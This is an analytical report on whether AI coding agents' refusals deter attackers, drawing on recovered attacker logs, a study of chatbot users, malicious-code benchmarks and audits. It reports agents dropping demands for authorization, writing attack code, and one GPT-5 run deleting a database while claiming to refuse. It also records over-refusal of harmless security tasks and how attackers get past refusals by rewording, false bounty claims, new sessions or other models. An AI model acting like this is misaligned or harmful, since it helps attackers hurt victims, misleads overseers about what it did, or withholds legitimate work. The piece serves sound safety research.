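The agent resisted early in two cases, one where the Telegram user told it to behave as a criminal hacker and one where the attacker in Mexico asked it to destroy evidence. The operators of Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit that Talos also examined, were more careful and gave each of more than a dozen specialized agents only a small part of the operation. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected during several months of attacks, mainly in Southeast Asia. Agents may therefore refuse early mostly when attackers are careless, though a handful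 of cases is too few to be confident.

Even a well-founded refusal did not necessarily carry over to the next conversation. Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who may have been a genuine security consultant for at least some of the work. In one conversation, the model refused to run an attack program against a live website and asked for written authorization. It also declined to produce a fake staff form for collecting passwords. In other conversations, the user briefly claimed to own the site or server before attacks that included attempts to guess passwords.

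The model sometimes dropped its demands for proof just as quickly. It often asked another user, who seemed to be a novice hoping to earn bug bounties, for the bounty's rules or a written agreement. Sometimes the user only repeated that the work was for a bug bounty, and the model continued without seeing either document.

Some attacks also failed for reasons unrelated to safety. The Portuguese speaker's agent tried about 1.9 million passwords against one site, and none worked. Gambit's later investigation of Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, found similar limits. The gang used Cursor, a coding agent owned by SpaceX, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside corporate networks it had already broken into. *Hackers Used AI Assistant Cursor for Attacks on Corporate Networks* says Gambit worked from 28 publicly accessible chat sessions and other material from the gang's servers.

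Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports ten victims between April and May 2026, while OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* cites a Reuters count of at least seven confirmed breaches. The agent helped the gang explore the networks but did not always succeed. A stalled attack is therefore weak evidence that a refusal worked, unless the logs show the refusal and what the attacker did next.

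## Do refusals deter people from trying again?

Most of the attackers in the recovered logs kept trying after a refusal, usually by rewording the request and in one clear case by changing models. People who give up rarely leave logs for investigators to find, so refusals may still deter some people. The best evidence on how people react to refusals comes from ordinary chatbot users, and it is mixed. Refusals made users of some models less likely to continue the conversation and had no clear effect on users of others. Some of those who left tried again in a new conversation.

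### What a refusal can do

A refusal can have four effects. It can stop the agent from doing the task at that moment. It can delay the user, who gets the same help later after arguing or rewording the request. It can make the user give up. It can also cause displacement, where the user gets the same thing done with another model or tool. One refusal can have several of these effects, for example when a user argues for an hour and then switches models.

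A refusal reliably prevents harm only if the attacker gives up. Delaying an attacker helps if the victim fixes the weakness in the meantime or the attacker runs out of patience. Sending an attacker to another tool helps if that tool is worse. According to an editor's note in the OALABS report, less restrictive models could probably have done the same work for the attacker who broke into 14 companies. If so, driving him to another model would have done little for his victims.

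Some of these effects are easier to see in attack logs than others. A stopped request is usually clear because the conversation contains a refusal and no later result. Delay is also visible: Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the August 2026 analysis of attackers' logs, describes how the user who wanted a denial-of-service tool had to keep persuading the model to continue. Displacement is visible only if the next tool also leaves records that investigators can find, as it did for the user who moved to an uncensored model. Someone who continued in a web browser on another computer would seem to have stopped.

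Giving up is the hardest reaction to detect, because a conversation that ends after a refusal may have ended for another reason. The user may have found the answer in a manual, opened another account or lost access to the machine.

### Who is missing from the logs

Cisco Talos concludes that when safeguards did engage, "they accomplished little". This fairly describes the people in its collection, but they are not typical of everyone who gets a refusal. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that the hackers had exposed the logs through their own security mistakes. The collection therefore includes only people who used an agent enough to leave logs worth studying and then failed to secure them.

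An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to help with an attack and it refuses them all. Of these, 900 give up, each leaving one short conversation on a home laptop. The other 100 persist and run the agent for months on rented or hijacked servers. If investigators find the logs of one in 20 persistent users but only one in 1,000 of those who gave up, they will collect logs from about five persistent users and one who gave up. Judging from those logs, refusals would seem to fail about five times in six, even though they deterred 900 of the 1,000 people.

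The true proportions could make refusals look much less effective, and nobody outside the AI companies can know them. Careful attackers are also missing from the logs, and they might switch models at the first refusal without leaving a trace. The logs may therefore understate both how often people give up and how often they switch to another model.

Published cases are also a selected sample, because companies and researchers write about attacks that had some success. The attackers in the case studies that Anthropic published in September 2026 include a political hacker, several people seeking money and a state spy, and each sustained a campaign against multiple victims. Someone who asked Claude for help with a break-in and gave up after a refusal would not become a case study.

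### Why ten blocks in 1,000 sessions is not a failure rate

The logs from the hijacked server contain ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions. It is tempting to read this as a failure rate of 99%. But the failure rate of refusals would be

*F* / *R*

where *R* is the number of refusals and *F* is the number after which the attacker got the same help anyway. Ten in 1,000 is the number of blocks divided by the number of sessions, which is a different quantity altogether.

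Counting sessions is a poor substitute for counting requests because one session can contain many requests. *SWE-chat*, the dataset of open-source developers' sessions, now averages about 13 user prompts and 110 tool calls per session. If the attacker's sessions were similar, the ten blocks were spread over about 13,000 prompts, or fewer than one per 1,000. His sessions may have contained fewer prompts, since he often gave Claude only a vague goal and left it to work.

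Blocks are also a poor measure of refusals, because a model can refuse in its own words without triggering the provider's filter. The count of ten covers only recorded policy violations, so *R* could be larger.

Most importantly, the agents never refused most of the requests, and a session without a refusal can't show whether one would have deterred the attacker. It may show that the safeguards missed something, which is a serious but separate failure. Measuring that failure would require knowing how many requests the agents should have refused. Some were harmless, such as the attacker's requests for help with his résumé and job applications. A block isn't reliable evidence that a request was harmful either, since OALABS triggered several while using Claude to build a tool for reading these logs.

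The attacker's success at rewording blocked requests suggests that refusals usually failed to deter him. But the ten blocks were not independent tests of deterrence, because once he had learned that rewording worked, he had good reason to do it again.

### An experiment hidden in chatbot logs

Kireyev (2026) studied a much broader group, people who used public chatbots between April 2023 and July 2025. The paper's title, *RAW*, is short for "refusal aversion in the wild", where refusal aversion is users' tendency to leave a conversation after a refusal.

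Users of Koala-13b, an early open chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted for the content of the requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points. The unadjusted comparison is misleading because models mostly refuse risky requests, and people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply.

The study gets around this problem by using the randomness in how chatbots choose their words. A model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. In one log, the model refused the same request for fan fiction nine times and wrote the story once. Chance therefore largely determines which conversation gets an answer, much as it would in an experiment that assigned refusals at random.

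Kireyev applied this to 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models. They came from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, both gathered from free chatbot services. Because four models appeared in two groups of conversations, there were 19 samples in all. The analysis covers only conversations whose opening message an automated moderation system scored as at least slightly risky. An AI judge decided whether the model's first reply was a refusal, and Kireyev then checked whether the user sent another message. The quantity of interest is

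*τ* = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]

Here *T* = 1 means that the model refused. *Y*(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if the user leaves, and *Y*(0) is the same user's outcome if the model had answered instead. So *τ* is the average effect of refusals on whether users continue, among the users who received them.

Nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a user who got a refusal, so Kireyev estimates it from similar conversations in which the model answered. For one of the refused fan-fiction requests, the estimate was a 29% chance that the user would have continued after an answer. The user left, so the conversation counts as 0 − 0.29 = −0.29. The method averages these differences over all refused conversations. It then corrects the average using the users who got an answer, since their behaviour shows where the predictions were too high or too low.

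Thirteen samples had enough data for a precise estimate. "Risk-weighted" samples contain only conversations that open with a risky message, drawn in large numbers from WildChat.

| Model | Conversations | Change in continuing (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risk-weighted | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risk-weighted | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
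| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risk-weighted | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risk-weighted | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risk-weighted | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
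| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risk-weighted | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no chat training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risk-weighted | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In seven samples, refusals made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, the interval includes zero, so there is no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. Kireyev's figures imply that about 34% of the refused users would have continued after an answer, and that about 17% still continued after the refusal. Refusal roughly halved the share who continued, but about two-thirds would have left even after an answer.

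The results assume that chance, rather than some unmeasured feature of the request, determines who gets a refusal. Signs of an attempt to trick the model, for instance, could affect both the reply and the user's persistence. In six of the 13 samples, a hidden factor would have to change the odds of a refusal more than threefold to overturn a comparison of matched conversations. In the others, a smaller change would be enough. When Kireyev used a different classifier to identify refusals, the drops remained clear for the three older GPT-4 versions but not for Vicuna-13b.

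The two results for GPT-4o differ widely, although both samples come from the same service and overlap in time. Kireyev takes this as evidence that the effect of a refusal depends partly on who is asking. An estimate from one group of chatbot users may not hold for another, especially one as different as hackers.

### The users who stayed

Kireyev also had an AI judge sort the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the 2,651 messages that contained text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request. Another 20% escalated, for example with threats, manipulation or attempts to make the model play a character without rules. 10% changed the subject, and 8% complained without trying again. Escalation was much rarer when the model had answered, at 6.5%.

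Nearly four in five of the users who stayed and wrote something still wanted what they had been refused. Kireyev's main outcome counts both retrying and changing the subject as continuing, so staying doesn't show that a user accepted the refusal.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo sample is the only one with a sizeable positive estimate, though the interval is so wide that the true effect could be negative. In this sample, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty and only made the model reply again. In a spot check, the model often then produced what it had just refused. Kireyev's second method paired each refused request with a similar one that the model answered. It gave an increase of 7.0 points, but only 1.9 when the two requests had to come from different users, which suggests that a group of persistent users produced most of the apparent increase.

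### Can the results carry over to coding agents?

A user who leaves a conversation may not have given up. In the three largest risk-weighted samples, the refused and answered requests came from the same IP address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. In one pair from the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, someone submitted the same text twice within a month, left the conversation where the model refused and continued the one where it complied. The refused conversation counts as a departure in the study, even though the person evidently wanted the same thing both times.

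These pairs do not give a retry rate, because several people can share an internet address and the answered conversation may sometimes have come first. But they show that leaving a conversation is weak evidence of giving up. Axios reports that some hackers in the Talos logs similarly got past coding agents' restrictions by starting a new session midway through a task.

The models are also old. The newest in the study is GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025, and today's models may refuse more consistently or explain their refusals better. The method needs requests that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The study therefore provides little evidence about requests that a model always refuses, such as a plain demand for ransomware. Users might give up on those sooner, since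 trying again would never work, or they might switch to another model sooner.

Refusals probably deter people using agents less than people using chatbots. Kireyev looked only at the first reply, when the user had typed one message and had little to lose by leaving. Coding agents often refuse late, after they have built a tool or broken into a network, and a user with a half-finished project has a stronger reason to continue. The user may also have paid for the agent and set it up on a server. Many of the requests that Kireyev quotes are for role-play, insults or fiction, which people may not want very much. A criminal who expects to make money from an attack has more reason to put up with refusals.

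On the other hand, a coding agent can be harder to replace than a chatbot. A novice who can't read the code depends on the agent for every repair, and the project might stop working if they switch to a weaker model. Neither consideration has been quantified, so Kireyev's range of 3 to 17 points is not an estimate for coding agents, let alone for attackers. The study does establish that refusals can change what some people do next, which the attack logs alone could not have shown.

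### Honest developers insist too

Even if attackers persist after a refusal, persistence would be an unreliable warning sign, because honest people constantly argue with coding agents. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts. In its Claude Code sessions, users objected to the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

*SWE-chat* calls these user objections "pushback", which includes corrections, rejections of the agent's work and reports that something is broken. The figures show that repeating or rewording an instruction is a normal part of working with a coding agent. They don't show how often honest users argue with a refusal, because the objections are not replies to refusals. In one session, a developer asked for a change to a project's README file, which explains what the software does, and the agent began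 running installation commands instead. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

The exact percentage is uncertain. A small language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human experts 79% of the time on whether a message was an objection. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. But arguing with an agent would be unusual only if the percentage were a huge overestimate.

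The subject of the user's argument is more informative. A developer who says three times that a button is in the wrong place wants a working button. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when someone asks three times for the same stolen password with a new story each time, though a genuine tester facing an over-cautious model might also try several explanations.

*SWE-chat* may omit sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely, because its logging tool saves a session when the developer commits code (records a change in the project's history). The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 30% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 51.2. Missing sessions can therefore make agents look much more successful than they are, and can also make refusals look less effective if people who gave up after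 a refusal are not recorded.

### The records that could answer the question

AI companies already have most of the information needed to measure deterrence. They can see which requests their models refused or their filters blocked, and what the same account did afterwards. Google, for instance, tracked the attacker who used the contest story for several weeks after Gemini's refusal. To measure deterrence, companies would have to do this for everyone whose request was refused, including people who never came back.

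A company could take one month's refusals and track each account for perhaps 90 days. If the user later got equivalent help, the company could measure how long that took. If the user kept using the agent for other work but never returned to the refused request, they may well have given up. An account that went silent would be harder to interpret, because the user might have switched to a competitor or been banned by the company.

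The follow-up would have to cover new sessions and linked accounts, or it would have the same difficulty as the chat study with people who leave one conversation and start another. It would also have to allow for stolen accounts. Axios reports that some hackers seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts, so the person who returns after a refusal may not be the one who received it. The results should also separate likely attackers from honest users, because a legitimate tester giving up counts against the refusal.

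To find out whether refusals caused the changes, the company would need a comparison group. Kireyev points out that a conventional experiment would require deliberately answering some risky requests, which is hard to justify. The company could instead use chance variation in whether the model refuses near-identical requests. Labelling refusals costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, or $9 for 30,000. Near-identical requests may be rarer in agent sessions, where the files and earlier steps differ. But a company could privately run a past request through the same model many times, with the tools disconnected, to estimate how often the model would refuse it. It could then compare users who were refused with users who were not but whose requests were about as likely to be refused.

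Companies could also test different ways of refusing without helping anyone they would otherwise turn away. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo sample, short refusals made users 16.6 points less likely to continue and long ones 9.6 points, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. An experiment could show fairly quickly whether the length of a refusal matters for coding agents.

Displacement would remain the hardest effect to measure because no company can see what a former user does with a competitor's model. Two companies could compare records of refused requests if they found a way to do so without exposing customers' conversations. Even then, they would miss anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer.

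## How often do coding agents refuse harmful requests in tests?

Outsiders rarely see how often coding agents refuse real attackers, so researchers send models harmful requests and count the refusals. Published rates range from 0% to 100%, sometimes for the same model. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. A model that refuses a blunt request for ransomware may agree to look for weaknesses in a government website, and some models refuse to explain an attack but will write the code for it.

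### How a refusal test works

A test begins with a set of requests that the researchers think a model should refuse, such as requests for ransomware or for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types). The refusal rate is

*R* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of requests, and *r*ᵢ is 1 if the model refused request *i* and 0 if it did not. The hard part is deciding which replies get a 1.

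With older models, a search for a stock phrase could catch most refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons, so the same search would miss many of their refusals. A model can also object and then comply, or decline the request and offer a harmless version of it, so researchers need to decide how to classify such replies before they start counting.

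A test can produce thousands of replies, so researchers often have another AI model judge them. Young and Moody report that MalwareBench, a 2025 set of malicious-code requests, compared three AI judges with experts' labels on 300 replies. The best judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the experts about 80% of the time, or about 90% when the four quality grades were merged into two. The other two agreed with the experts less than 70% of the time. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore come from judging errors rather than a real difference.

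Tests of coding agents can check what an agent does as well as what it says. RedCode runs the agent's commands in a sealed-off environment and uses scripts to check their effects. JAWS-Bench checks whether the agent complied, whether the attack succeeded, whether the code was valid and whether it ran. In its simplest setting, agents accepted 61% of the requests on average, but only 27% of the attacks ran from start to finish. Agents often accepted a request without producing a working attack, so the acceptance rate alone would exaggerate the danger, and counting those failures as refusals would make the agents look more cautious than they were.

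A model that refused everything would score 100% on a test made up only of harmful requests, so a test also needs legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones. JailbreakBench pairs 100 kinds of misuse with 100 harmless counterparts, and Meta's CyberSecEval 2 measures how often a model declines harmless requests about security. These sets show whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones or just refuses anything that mentions hacking, but they don't show how much refusals hinder working defenders.

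### Thirteen sets of malicious requests

In May 2026, Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests, dating from July 2023 to October 2025. Their main complaint is that refusal rates from different sets can't be compared.

Published refusal rates vary widely. AdvBench reported that models with safety training refused its plain requests almost every time. RMCBench tested 11 models and found an average refusal rate of 29%, while MalwareBench tested 29 models and found a rate of 61% for undisguised requests. CIRCLE, which asks models to run programs that use up a computer's memory, disk space or processing power, found refusal rates of 7.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 0.5% for GPT-4.1. Each benchmark used its own requests and selection of models, so the figures don't show whether the models or the requests caused the differences. All of these figures are also too old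 to describe current models.

The review also found that none of the thirteen teams reported how often independent annotators agreed on the refusal labels. Some teams labelled everything themselves, and others relied on automated checks. The sets also use different malware categories and contain few requests about firmware (the software built into devices) or supply-chain attacks, which reach victims by tampering with software they already trust.

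Ten of the thirteen sets test only one message and one reply, which is the most serious gap for coding agents. Of the other three, RedCode and JAWS-Bench follow an agent through a task, and MOCHA spreads a request over a conversation. The few results from longer tests suggest that the difference is large. In MOCHA, one model's refusal rate was 54 points lower over several turns than in a single exchange. JAWS-Bench found that attacks were about 1.6 times as likely to succeed when the model ran inside an agent harness.

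Anyone can also download the sets without an identity check, and Young and Moody worry that criminals will copy them. Open access could distort the scores too, because developers might deliberately or accidentally train a model on the same requests that researchers later use to test it.

Young and Moody have a stake in these complaints because they published a competing collection, for which they restrict access and report how often the judges agree. They also reviewed the published papers without rerunning any tests. But most of their points are easy to check, and the published rates vary widely, which supports their main point.

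### Refusing to explain but agreeing to code

Many test sets count both a request to explain how keyloggers work and a request for a working keylogger as malicious, but models can treat the two very differently. In the review, Young and Moody report that thirteen coding models almost always refused requests for harmful explanations but refused requests for the matching code less often. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models.

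The review says that the models were "complying" with code requests at lower rates, but it must mean that they were refusing them at lower rates. A model that refuses nearly every request for an explanation can hardly comply with code requests much less often.

If the gap is real, it is in the wrong direction. Young and Moody argue that coding models should refuse more readily than general chatbots, because someone who gets code may be able to run it straight away, whereas someone who gets an explanation still has to write the program.

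The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, however. It comes from the authors' own benchmark, which was unpublished when they wrote the review. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes the requests prepared for that benchmark. There are 1,554 for code and only 388 for knowledge, so the two groups cannot be matched one to one. The requests came from four older sets. Two of these, RMCBench and MalwareBench, contain only requests for code, so every request for knowledge must come from the other two. One of those, AdvBench, also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation. Models may refuse requests about some of those subjects more readily than requests about hacking, whether they ask for code or knowledge, and this could account for part of the gap.

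Even a moderate gap can make a test's overall score misleading. Let *w* be the share of requests in a set that ask for an explanation. The overall refusal rate is then

*R* = *w* × *R*(explain) + (1 − *w*) × *R*(code)

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests for explanations and 40% of harmful requests for code. Its overall refusal rate is 84% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40) on a test set where four-fifths of the requests are for explanations and the rest are for code, but 51% (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 40) if those proportions are reversed. A reader who saw only the two scores would think they came from different models, one much safer than the other.

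Real test sets differ even more than this. Only about a quarter of AdvBench's requests ask for code, while all of MalwareBench's do, so the imaginary model would score about 82% on AdvBench and 40% on MalwareBench.

### Sorting the requests

The obvious remedy is to report separate rates for requests for code and requests for knowledge. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) pooled 6,675 requests from eight of the thirteen sets and had five AI models label each one as asking for code or for knowledge, with at least three votes needed for a label. The models labeled 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. For the other four, neither label got three votes.

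At least four judges agreed on 95% of the requests. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because judges who label most requests as code will often agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several judges, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time (*P*ₒ). About 71% of the labels were "code", so two judges labelling at random in those proportions would agree by chance about 59% of the time (*P*ₑ = 0.71² + 0.29²). That gives a kappa of about 0.77, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

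Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when nearly all the requests are of one kind. On MalwareBench, pairs of judges agreed 98.9% of the time, yet kappa was slightly below zero because chance alone would produce almost the same agreement. Young and Moody therefore report both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

They also checked whether the labels depended on the choice of judges by comparing them with labels from an earlier version of the collection, which five different models had judged. The two panels agreed on 94% of the 3,133 requests that both had labeled. This is good evidence that AI models can consistently distinguish requests for code from requests for knowledge. But all ten judges were AI models, and the review criticizes other test sets for having no human labels to check such judges against.

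The labels also don't show whether a model should refuse. The collection includes 1,377 requests from Scam2Prompt, which look like ordinary programming tasks and never state a harmful purpose. The danger is that the model's code will contain a link to a scam website, so the model should write the program without the link rather than refuse. Another 1,995 requests come from ASTRA, which presents harmful tasks as professional security work. Together, the two sets make up 62% of the code requests. A low refusal rate on these would be much less alarming than a low rate on explicit requests for ransomware, so the sets still need separate scores.

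*Code as a Weapon* provides a better set of requests for testing coding models but does not test how models respond to them, so those results have to come from other studies.

### Agents facing real websites

Whether an agent should refuse to probe a website depends on whose website it is, and a written request may not make that clear. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, by researchers at Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, proposes that an agent examine the target before deciding. Under this framework, the agent should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid or transport systems, where the damage could be catastrophic, and always help with obvious practice targets, such as servers built for capture-the-flag contests. The decision depends on context in all other cases, which the researchers say include most security work.

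They then tested eight models on three tiers of web security tasks connected with the four forbidden areas. The first tier used bare practice pages with security flaws, which the researchers presented as part of real websites. These pages were harmless, so refusing was an error. In the second tier, the researchers put the same flaws into detailed pages that blended in with the content of real sites. In the third, the agent visited unaltered sites and planned a security assessment, but had no permission to attack anything. The researchers ran each task five times.

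| Model | Refused harmless practice pages | Refused realistic sites | Refused to plan an assessment of real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

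Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all the harmless practice pages and none of the realistic sites, which is the opposite of the correct behavior under the framework. GPT-5.2 did best on the realistic sites but also refused all the practice pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most useful on the practice pages, mainly because it rarely refused anything.

According to the conference abstract of *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, six of the eight models never refused to identify weaknesses in real systems. This matches the last column, where the agents only had to inspect a site and write a plan. In the second tier, where they looked for flaws and tried to exploit them, six models refused at most 5% of the time, and three of those never refused. The two groups of six differ slightly, since GPT-5.1 Codex Max never refused to write a plan but refused about a fifth of the realistic tasks.

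The agents complied even when they could tell that the sites were real and not practice targets. The researchers replayed each run up to the agent's first look at the site and asked the model whether the site was real. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of the unaltered sites as real and GPT-5.1 Codex Max recognized 98%, yet neither refused any planning tasks. In the 800 second-tier runs, agents examined the target and then refused because of what they found only 18 times.

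The researchers conclude that the models decide whether to refuse based almost entirely on the request. The test requests presented the work as legitimate, so the low refusal rates don't show that these models would help with an openly criminal attack. The researchers also ran every model in OpenAI's Codex harness, which may have suited OpenAI's models better than the others. All eight models are now at least a generation old.

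The framework may be right that agents should examine a target before acting, but its proposed rules for what they should do next may be too strict. Hospitals and power companies also hire penetration testers, and an agent that always refused to test their systems would leave some of the most important targets less well defended. Examining a website can show that it belongs to a hospital, but not whether the hospital has agreed to a test.

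*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* bases refusal decisions on the content of the request instead of the target. It criticizes test sets that label every request as simply safe or unsafe, often without giving a reason, and proposes weighing how much an answer would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. This approach might allow a request to look for a common flaw in a hospital's website, which a target-based approach would refuse. Until researchers agree on such cases, a refusal rate for dual-use requests will partly measure how often the model's decisions match the test designers' opinions.

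### Developers' scores and longer audits

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. At least one Anthropic card gives separate results for single harmful requests, single harmless requests, longer conversations and malicious use of Claude Code.

Scores on single requests are close to perfect. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the Opus 4.5 model card, reports that the model scored 99.78% on harmful requests of all kinds. The commentary calls this test saturated, meaning that scores are too high to separate good models from better ones, and focuses more on the harmless requests. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of those, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and cybersecurity was one of the main areas affected.

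On a separate test, Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests, but 150 requests are too few to rule out occasional failures. A model that complied with 2% of such requests would still refuse all 150 about one time in 20. The test requests may also be easier to recognize as harmful than the ones attackers actually send.

Independent auditors tested the same model, Opus 4.5, in much longer conversations. They split Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 205 testable rules and had another AI model try to make Claude break them, using simulated tools and up to 30 turns per conversation. In one conversation, Opus 4.5 wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power stations and water plants. This is consistent with its perfect score on the 150 requests, because those came from a fixed list, while the auditing model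 adapted to each reply and kept searching for a failure.

The audit also found rapid improvement. The auditors confirmed violations in 30 of 200 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, 9 of 204 with Opus 4.5 and 4 of 205 with Sonnet 4.6. They found no violations involving harmful or dual-use requests in Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. Most of the rules are unrelated to hacking, so these counts are not refusal rates for coding. The counts are also noisy because the auditors mostly ran one conversation per rule and relied on AI models to judge the results.

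The same auditors tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own rules and confirmed violations in ten of 197 conversations with GPT-5 and seven of 197 with GPT-5.2. In one of the GPT-5 violations, the model deleted a simulated customer database and then wrote that it could not carry out actions meant to cause maximum damage. A judge that read only the closing message would have recorded a refusal, so a judge of coding agents has to check the order of events as well as the words.

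Newer models do not improve on every measure. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30, 2026) reports that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code's cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It raised concerns sooner, for instance by asking what a program was for before starting to write it. In the attackers' logs, by contrast, agents often objected only after doing much of the work.

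Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, also from June, scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on tests of coding and computer-use safety. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its claude.ai chat service improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A coding agent runs on different instructions, so it may not get the same benefit.

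A model's refusal rate also doesn't measure what the filters around it block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two November releases are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. When a researcher tests Fable, the safeguards may therefore block a request before the model can refuse it.

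Young and Moody had a similar problem with one of their judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It only had to label requests, but it returned errors on 123 of them, and did so again on every retry. They traced the errors to the content policy of the company hosting the model. Counting those errors as refusals would have attributed the host's filtering to the model.

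## What do agents offer in place of a refused request?

Refusal tests usually score each reply as either compliance or refusal, but many replies fall in between. An agent might explain an attack without carrying it out, or agree to inspect a website but not change it. OpenAI has trained its models to give such replies since 2025, and in its own tests these replies were more useful than refusals and at least as safe overall. But most of the evidence comes from chatbots, and a coding agent can offer alternative actions as well as alternative answers.

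### From a bare no to full help

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out whether a company's login page can withstand password guessing. The agent has no evidence that the company has agreed to this. It could respond in at least seven ways:

| Reply | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Says no and nothing else |
| Explained refusal | Says no because it cannot tell whether the company has agreed |
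| General advice | Describes which defences stop password guessing |
| Harmless version | Builds a practice login page on the user's machine and tests that |
| Narrower task | Looks for signs that the page limits login attempts, but guesses no passwords |
| Conditional help | Offers to run the test once the user shows written permission |
| Full help | Runs the test |

An agent can combine several of these alternatives, for instance by explaining its refusal and then offering a practice page. Conditional help differs from the others because the agent does everything the user asked if it accepts the user's evidence.

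The provider can also offer an alternative after its filters block a request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because these safeguards also hinder harmless users, ChatGPT and Codex let people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### Written scope and read-only checks

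The attackers' logs that Talos collected contain some of the clearest examples from real agents. When the novice bounty hunter in those logs asked for a test of a company's systems, the model replied that testing without authorization would break US computer crime law. It requested a link to the bounty program or a written scope, a document that sets out what a tester may attack and how.

In another exchange, the model offered the narrower task of confirming two suspected weaknesses by reading the site's responses. It would not create or delete anything, or send fake events to the company's error-monitoring service, on the grounds that these would be unauthorized changes to a live system even under a bug bounty.

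This is a sensible limit when the agent can't verify permission. Reading a response is less likely to break something than deleting a record, and a bounty hunter can often show that a flaw exists without exploiting it fully. But read-only access can still do harm, such as invading people's privacy. Another user in the Talos logs had an agent find recordings from live surveillance cameras.

The model did not always insist on a written scope, although a real one lets an agent check whether each action is allowed, whereas the statement "this is a bug bounty" doesn't rule anything out. In the same logs, the apparently genuine bounty researcher's file listed permitted targets, excluded some types of flaw, and allowed only tests that didn't require logging in. The model cooperated, and the project produced more than 40 findings.

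### How safe-completion training works

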